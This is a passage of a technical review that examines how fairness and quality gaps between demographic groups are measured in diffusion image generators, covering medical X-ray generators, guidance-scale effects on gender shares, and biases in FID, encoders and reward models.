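The two approaches may be compatible, since they act mostly at different noise levels. But neither is reliable evidence that classes should generally share more or less. The penalty from Qin and colleagues, which also encourages sharing, has had mixed results in later tests. In a comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, it lowered overall FID on CIFAR-100 from 7.70 to 6.02, but in one by Chen and colleagues, it raised FID for the rare TinyImageNet classes from 40.1 to 48.1.

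### Chest X-rays for rare groups of patients

Medical researchers generate images when they lack real ones, so poor quality in rare groups is a practical problem. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) divided patients into 32 groups by combinations of age, sex and race. The training set had 62,094 chest X-rays, but the rarest groups had only 47 to 92 each, from 26 to 48 patients.

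The CompDiff study compared three generators, all built on Stable Diffusion 2.1. RoentGen-v2 receives the patient's age, sex and race in the text prompt. FairDiffusion uses the same prompts and also adapts the weight of each group's denoising loss during training. CompDiff, the study's own method, encodes age, sex and race separately from the text and does not adapt the loss weights. The separate encoding lets it combine what it has learned about Asian patients and about patients over 80, even if few patients in the training data are both.

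FairDiffusion and RoentGen-v2 therefore differ mainly in their loss weights, so comparing them is a useful test of loss balancing. But Ibrahim and colleagues do not report the loss for each group, so it is unknown whether FairDiffusion's weights reduced the gap between groups.

To combine quality and fairness in one number, they use equity-scaled FID. It adds to the overall FID, *F*, the average distance between *F* and the FID of each of the *G* groups:

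$$\text{ES-FID}=F+\frac1G\sum_{a}\left|F-F_a\right|$$

The table gives results with features from RadImageNet, a network trained on radiological images. The third row is the second row minus the first:

| | RoentGen-v2 | FairDiffusion | CompDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FID | 8.62 | 8.85 | 6.64 |
| Equity-scaled FID, age × sex × race | 14.2 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| Average distance from overall FID | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
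| Precision | 0.329 | 0.344 | 0.396 |
| Recall | 0.480 | 0.234 | 0.387 |
| Coverage | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.139 |

CompDiff has the best equity-scaled FID because its images are better overall. The groups lie about as far from the overall score with all three generators (third row).

Even the third row doesn't measure the gap between groups. Suppose a generator has an overall FID of 7 and an FID of 12 for each of two groups. Its equity-scaled FID is 12, although the groups are equal. Another generator with the same overall FID and group scores of 7 and 13 has an equity-scaled FID of 10, which is better, although its groups are six points apart.

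Adapting the loss weights barely changed equity-scaled FID, and recall was half as high. Ibrahim and colleagues consider recall unstable, because a generated image far from all the others gets a very large sphere that can contain many real images. Coverage avoids this by drawing the spheres around the real images and counting how many contain a generated one. FairDiffusion had slightly better coverage than RoentGen-v2.

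Two radiologists saw a much clearer difference when they rated images for realism from 1 to 5 without knowing the source. FairDiffusion averaged 4.13, RoentGen-v2 2.36 and CompDiff 4.17. All the images were of patient groups that the researchers had left out of training, and each method's images came from one selected model per set of omitted groups. Still, adapting the loss weights may have made the images much more realistic without improving equity-scaled FID.

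### Groups with no training images

Loss balancing cannot reweight a group that has no training data, because such a group has no training loss. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this case. They removed the eight rarest groups from one version of the training data and the next eight from another, and trained each generator three times on both versions.

CompDiff had the lowest average FID in all 16 omitted groups. On average, its FID was 2.4 points lower than RoentGen-v2's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.7. It was 1.2 points lower than FairDiffusion's, but the interval for this difference runs from 2.6 points lower to 0.1 higher, so the difference may be due to chance.

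All three generators also began to overfit when trained on the full dataset. In one run of CompDiff, FID on validation images reached its minimum of 63.5 at step 3,500 and rose to 137.4 by step 30,000. (These figures use ordinary Inception features, which give much higher values.) FairDiffusion's rose from 86.9 at step 11,000 to 123.7. The researchers therefore used earlier versions of each network, a form of early stopping.

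They chose the stopping point from scores for all patients together. If the rarest groups overfit sooner, a stopping point that suits the average patient may be too late for them. Tracking held-out loss separately for each group would help show whether this happens, but a held-out fifth of each of the rarest groups would contain only about 9 to 18 images.

### FID from few images

Small groups also have few real test images, which makes FID too high on average. Suppose a generator is perfect and an evaluator compares 50 of its images with 50 real ones. The average value of each feature will differ slightly between the two sets by chance, and FID includes the sum of the squares of these differences. With 2,048 independent features that each have a standard deviation of 1, this sum alone adds an average of 2,048 × 2/50, or about 82, to FID. It adds about 6.8 with 600 images of each kind and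 0.08 with 50,000.

Errors in the covariances raise FID further. Twenty images can vary in at most 19 independent directions, so their covariance matrix contains no information about variation in the other 2,029.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured this bias by recalculating FID for large patient groups with fewer images. For the same generator and patient group, FID was 12% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25% higher with 60. They tried to correct for this by extrapolating to an infinite number of images, but starting from 150 images, the correction removed only 36% of the difference from the full-sample score.

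They also calculated the kernel Inception distance, or KID. It compares how similar generated images are to real ones with how similar the images within each set are to each other:

$$\text{KID}=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are different real images, *y* and *y*′ are different generated ones, *k* measures similarity, and the bars mark averages over pairs. Leaving out each image's similarity to itself removes the bias. KID stayed about the same on average as the number of images fell, but individual scores still varied by chance.

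Ibrahim and colleagues compared three generators within each patient group, treating groups with fewer than twenty test images separately. They could not distinguish the generators in those small groups. In the 16 groups with at least twenty test images, CompDiff always had the lowest FID, on average 15% below RoentGen-v2 and 18% below FairDiffusion. The equity-scaled scores of 12.1, 14.2 and 14.3 include every group, but leaving out the smallest ones did not change the generators' ranking.

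Twenty images are still very few. The bias largely cancels when two generators are compared on the same patients with the same number of images, but not when a patient group with 20 images is compared with one with 600. Part of the 5.5-point distance in the table therefore probably comes from the difference in group size.

Using equal numbers of images doesn't solve the whole problem. In the experiment that omitted some groups from training, FID was typically 13% lower for those groups than for groups with plenty of training data. The difference was 14% with equal numbers of images and 16% with KID. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the generators did better on the groups left out of training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that X-rays within a rare group may be more alike and so easier to match. They warn against using these scores to rank patient groups, but testing whether equal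 losses produce equal quality would require that kind of comparison.

### Variance between skin tones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, do compare FID between patient groups. Their method shows the network rare combinations of disease and patient group more often, adds a loss that encourages differences between classes, and trains on doctors' choices between pairs of images. They measure fairness by the variance of FID across groups, which fell in all three kinds of image they tested:

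| Images | Groups | Stable Diffusion | FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Light, medium and dark skin | 862.2 | 317.3 |
| Brain MRI | Under 75, 75 and over | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Women, men | 11.8 | 4.0 |

Variance is in squared units, so it exaggerates the improvement for skin images. The standard deviation of FID across skin tones fell from about 29 points to 18. Some reduction is expected because FairGen's images were better overall. But if its 10.1% improvement in FID had applied equally to every skin tone, the variance would have fallen only to about 697, so most of the reduction came from a change in the relative differences between groups.

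The training method combines resampling with doctors' preferences and an additional loss, so it can't show what a smaller loss gap alone would do. Resampling affects the balance of the denoising loss, but the other two changes could also have narrowed the differences in FID.

Sample size may account for part of the remaining variance. The skin dataset has 2,150 images, and only 10.6% of them, or about 230, show dark skin. Calculating KID, or using the same number of images for each skin tone, would help separate this effect from real differences in quality.

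## Text-to-image portraits under changed sampling and different metrics

Changing the sampler can affect a generator's pictures of men and women differently, even though the network and its group losses stay the same. In text-to-image generators, one sampler setting is the guidance scale. Temperature in language models can also affect groups differently.

### The guidance scale

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. At every denoising step, the program runs the network twice on the same noisy image *x*, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅. It then exaggerates the difference between the two outputs:

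$$\hat D(x)=D(x;\varnothing)+w\,\left[D(x;c)-D(x;\varnothing)\right]$$

Here *w* is the guidance scale. If the network outputs 0.4 for a pixel with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the real one, a scale of 1 leaves the real-prompt output unchanged at 0.5, and a scale of 4 raises it to 0.8. Higher scales make pictures match the prompt better but reduce their variety.

Classifier guidance, an older method, uses a separate classifier that recognises a label such as "smiling" in noisy images. At each step, the program changes the image in the direction that raises the label's probability fastest. A scale of 0 turns this kind of guidance off.

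In theory, both methods multiply the probability of every image by *f*(*x*) to the power of *w*, where *f*(*x*) is the probability that the prompt or label fits the image. This can change how often each group appears. Suppose 60% of a model's pictures show women when the prompt is empty, and 50% do when the prompt asks for an accountant. The prompt has lowered the ratio of women to men from 1.5 to 1, a factor of 2/3. If the prompt fits all pictures of the same gender equally well, each further unit of guidance multiplies the ratio by 2/3 again. At a scale of 4, the ratio is 0.30, so only 23% of the accountants are women, compared with 50% at a scale of 1.

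### Shares of men and women

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with coloured digits. The share of red images in the training data ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the digit. At a guidance scale of 1, a diffusion model reproduced these shares to within about 2 points, but its output drifted further from them as the scale rose. The same model's output also drifted in opposite directions under two classifiers, one trained on the original data and one on data with the colour shares reversed.

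Kim and colleagues split the error in a group's share into two parts. The model bias is the error at a reference guidance scale, and the guidance bias is the change in error between that scale and the one the user picks. If the target is 50% women and a generator produces 40% at the reference scale and 25% at a higher one, the model bias is −10 points and the guidance bias is −15. Most earlier fairness methods deal with the model bias at one scale.

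Their own method, StayFair, changes only the guidance. For text-to-image models, it replaces the empty prompt with one shifted towards men or women, and a search finds the shift that keeps the shares most stable for each prompt. For classifier guidance, it retrains the classifier with a fairness penalty. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across guidance scales, in percentage points:

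| Generator and prompts | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, "smiling" | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| CelebA faces, "blond hair" | 39.2 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.2, 33 occupations | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, debiased by fine-tuning, 33 occupations | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, debiased by editing its attention layers, 33 occupations | 13.2 | 7.6 |

The last two generators had been trained for fairness at a scale of 7.5, but their shares still drifted at other scales. Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales reduced the drift from 19.3 to 12.0 points, but the average distance from an even split rose from 14.1 to 16.5.

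StayFair makes the shares more stable, but they can remain very uneven. On FLUX.2, the largest distance from an even split, averaged over occupations, fell only from 44.3 to 36.0 points. Most of that imbalance is already present at the lowest scale.

FLUX.2 also had an asymmetry like the one in the accountant example. Guidance tended to raise the share of women only in occupations where that share was already above about 63%, and to lower it in the others. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the empty prompt, which appears to produce more women than men. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, the threshold fell to 50%, which supports their explanation.

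### Equal classifier losses and changing shares

Kim and colleagues prove that guidance has the same target group shares at every scale if *f*(*x*) has the same distribution in every group at every noise level. This condition is stricter than equal losses. Suppose a set of smiling faces is half men and half women. A classifier gives every man's face a 0.4 probability of smiling. It gives half the women's faces 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average loss, −log *f*(*x*), is 0.92 for both groups, but guidance would raise the women's share to 56% at a scale of 1, 68% at 2 and 89% at 4.

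The women's faces would also become less varied. At a scale of 4, 99.6% of them would be the kind that the classifier rates at 0.8, while the mix of men's faces would not change. Recall for women could therefore fall sharply with no change in any training loss.

As part of the CelebA experiment, Kim and colleagues tested loss balancing in the classifier. They trained one classifier with every group sampled equally often and another with group DRO. For smiling faces, the women's share then varied by 11.0 points with one classifier and 11.9 with the other. For blond hair, it varied by about 29 to 33 points. Both methods reduced the drift, but they left much more of it than StayFair, which trains the classifier to give similar ranges of probabilities to men and women.

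The theorem describes the target distribution of guidance, which a real sampler may not reach. Kim and colleagues prove their result for the sampler's actual output only when the data are normally distributed and the guidance takes a simple form. Their experiments also measure how often men and women appear, not how good each group's pictures are.

### Changing the quality gap without retraining

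Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias*, used a different kind of guidance to reduce quality gaps between groups. They start from a score called DQA. For groups *A* and *B*, and for all images *I* together, it compares the distances *d* between generated and real images:

$$\text{DQA}=\frac{\left|\,d(A_{\text{gen}},A_{\text{real}})-d(B_{\text{gen}},B_{\text{real}})\,\right|}{d(I_{\text{gen}},I_{\text{real}})}$$

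If the distance is 12 for women, 8 for men and 10 for everyone, DQA is 0.4. During sampling, the program adjusts the unfinished pictures to lower this score. A second term lowers the overall distance, so the program can't close the gap just by making one group's pictures worse.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares average similarities between images in the same way as KID. It depends on an image encoder, the pretrained network that computes the features. Jung and colleagues tried two encoders for the guidance, DINO and CLIP. DINO learned from images alone and CLIP from images with captions. They scored the results with DINO features and several other measures:

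| | No added guidance | Guided with DINO | Guided with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MMD | 109.93 | 96.38 | 110.23 |
| MMD gap | 12.57 | 9.12 | 10.68 |
| FID | 137.19 | 138.97 | 138.06 |
| FID gap | 12.85 | 11.22 | 10.85 |
| TOPIQ gap | 0.0167 | 0.0164 | 0.0170 |
| BLIP gap | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |

DINO guidance reduced the MMD gap between men and women by 27% and the FID gap by 13%, without changing the network. The guidance was built to lower MMD, so the drop in the MMD gap is weaker evidence of better pictures. FID uses a different encoder, so the drop in its gap is more convincing, but overall FID got slightly worse.

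The other two measures, TOPIQ and BLIP, barely changed. TOPIQ is a network that predicts how people would rate an image's quality, and BLIP is a model that answers questions about images. The guided pictures may be more equal only in details that these two measures don't detect. When Jung and colleagues applied the same method to chest X-rays, they found that it mainly refined the texture and that the improvement might seem subtle to users.

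A survey of people in *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) gives more direct evidence that sampling can affect groups unequally. The paper tested SEGA, which edits an image by adding an extra guidance term during sampling. SEGA lowered face quality in every demographic group, but by different amounts. The unedited faces also differed in quality between groups, except in a set of celebrity portraits from Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the result was inconclusive.

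### Portraits with the same damage

A measured quality gap can also come from the metric. To test this, Jung and colleagues made portraits in which the damage should be the same for every group and checked whether the encoders still reported a gap. They used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of men and women from four racial groups in ten professions, including nurses, pilots and firefighters. The best version used 40 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They then created five worse versions by changing the sampler's settings:

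- a guidance scale of 1
- 20 steps instead of 40
- stronger noise at the start
- no final refinement stage
- all of these changes together

Jung and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people rate so many pictures, so they checked the damage with four automatic quality models. Average scores fell significantly in every damaged version. The drop did not differ significantly between pictures of men and women for any version or model.

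But a non-significant difference doesn't show that the damage was equal, especially when the damage is small. On the MUSIQ model, the average score fell from 72.6 to 70.1 in the version with all the changes. The drop differed by 0.6 between men and women, about a quarter of the average drop. On another model, WaDIQaM, the difference was more than half the size of the drop.

The quality models may also have missed much of the damage, since the version with all the changes scored about the same as the one with only stronger noise. If a model can't detect the additional damage, its scores can't show that this damage was equal for men and women.

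The check also compares only the drops in quality, not the starting quality. If the undamaged portraits of women were already worse, even a perfectly accurate encoder would show a gap, and the test would wrongly treat it as an encoder error. The check covers only gender, so it provides no evidence that the damage was equal across racial groups.

### Uneven encoders and quality models

Jung and colleagues found DINO more reliable than CLIP for comparing men and women. CLIP grouped well-made portraits correctly by gender, but it often placed poor ones with the wrong gender. For example, it could group a badly drawn female firefighter with the men. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) notes that CLIP models tend to associate women with prompts about nursing, so the profession in a portrait may influence its CLIP features when the face is unclear.

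This kind of error alone can create a gap in measured quality. Suppose a single feature averages 0 in real men's portraits and 10 in real women's, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and 10% of the generator's portraits in each group are bad. If the encoder gives the bad portraits in both groups the features of real men's portraits, FID is 0 for men and 5.7 for women, and precision is about 100% for men and 90% for women.

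CLIP's mistakes could also affect the measured group shares. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to label the people in their text-to-image pictures as men or women. They discarded uncertain labels, but low guidance scales tend to produce worse pictures, so some of the measured drift might come from labelling errors that become rarer as the scale rises.

Jung and colleagues asked BLIP and PaliGemma, two models that answer questions about images, whether a picture was real or fake and whether the person's limbs were distorted. PaliGemma's answers were similar for men and women on the first question but not on the second, while BLIP showed the opposite pattern. The differences between racial groups were much larger for both models. They see this as a sign of racial bias, but without a check of how distorted the images of each racial group were, some of the difference could reflect the images themselves.

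Models trained on a narrow kind of image did worse than more general ones. A version of TOPIQ trained on faces had a much larger gap than one trained on many kinds of photograph. The general version was also one of the four models used to check whether the damage was equal, so its good result is partly circular.

Jung and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied artificial distortions to real chest X-rays. This is a cleaner test because the distortions don't depend on how well a generator draws each group. The gap between men and women was smallest for a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and larger for networks of the same design trained on the X-rays.

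These findings bear on the face generators trained with loss balancing, because Vérine and colleagues computed precision and recall with a version of DINOv2 they had further trained on FFHQ faces. That specialised training may have made its features less even between men and women, although Jung and colleagues did not test that network. Many of the gaps Vérine and colleagues reported were only a few points, so an uneven encoder could account for a large part of them. Repeating the measurements with the original DINOv2 would be an easy way to check this.

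### A classifier trained on generated X-rays

Jung and colleagues also tested whether more equal image quality has practical benefits. They generated 1,000 chest X-rays for each gender and each of 15 labels (14 diseases and "no findings"), added them to real X-rays, and trained a network to diagnose the diseases. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, given here as a percentage.

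They then used DQA to select two smaller sets from the same generated images, each with 200 images per gender and label. In the "fair" set, men's and women's images were about equally close to real ones, with a DQA of 0.09. In the "unfair" set, DQA was 0.55. The AUC gap is the difference between men and women, averaged over the labels:

| Generated images added | Overall AUC | Average AUC gap |
|---|---|---|
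| None | 83.10 | 2.40 ± 0.36 |
| All | 85.35 | 2.45 ± 0.35 |
| Fair set | 85.27 | 2.16 ± 0.36 |
| Unfair set | 85.54 | 2.62 ± 0.39 |

The gap was 0.46 points smaller with the fair set than with the unfair one, but each figure has an error of almost 0.4, so the difference may be due to chance. The increase from 2.40 to 2.45 when all the images were added is far too small to support the paper's conclusion that the full set made the classifier less fair.

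A second experiment had a similar result. Generating the additional X-rays with DQA guidance gave an average AUC gap between 2.17 and 2.31 at four settings, compared with 2.52 without guidance. But the errors are again about 0.35, and all four settings are compared with the same unguided result. More equal images may well produce a fairer classifier, but the experiments are too noisy to establish this.

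### Other problems with the metrics

FID can fail even when groups aren't being compared. *Rethinking FID* (2024) found that FID did not reflect increasing distortion in images, while a metric called CMMD ranked the sets of images correctly. CMMD combines MMD with CLIP features, so it may be better than FID for ranking generators overall and still be a poor choice for comparing men with women.

In medical imaging, *Metrics that matter* (2025) found that FID and similar distances correlated poorly with how useful the generated images were for a practical task. It recommends combining several metrics with tests on real tasks and, where possible, expert inspection. Diversity scores can also be a problem because they may depend on the number of samples, which *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) examines for two such scores, Vendi and RKE.

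Scoring pictures one at a time avoids some of these problems but can introduce others. Many researchers use reward models, which predict people's preferences between pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that these models contain demographic biases. Optimising a generator for their scores disproportionately sexualised women, reinforced gender and racial stereotypes, and reduced the variety of people in the pictures. The reward score could therefore rise while pictures of women get worse. StayFair's image quality results rely partly on PickScore, which is a reward model.

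General-purpose AI models that can rate images have a related weakness. Chen, Pan and colleagues report in *Mitigating Perception Bias* that such a model can give different quality ratings to images with different content, even when people rate their quality about the same.

Some automatic measures give similar results across demographic groups. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested measures that check whether a photograph is good enough for face recognition. Across four datasets, most showed no substantial differences by age, gender or skin tone. The exceptions were average brightness and the range between light and dark, which both varied with skin tone. These measures rate one photograph at a time, so the findings don't extend to FID, precision or recall, which compare whole collections of images.
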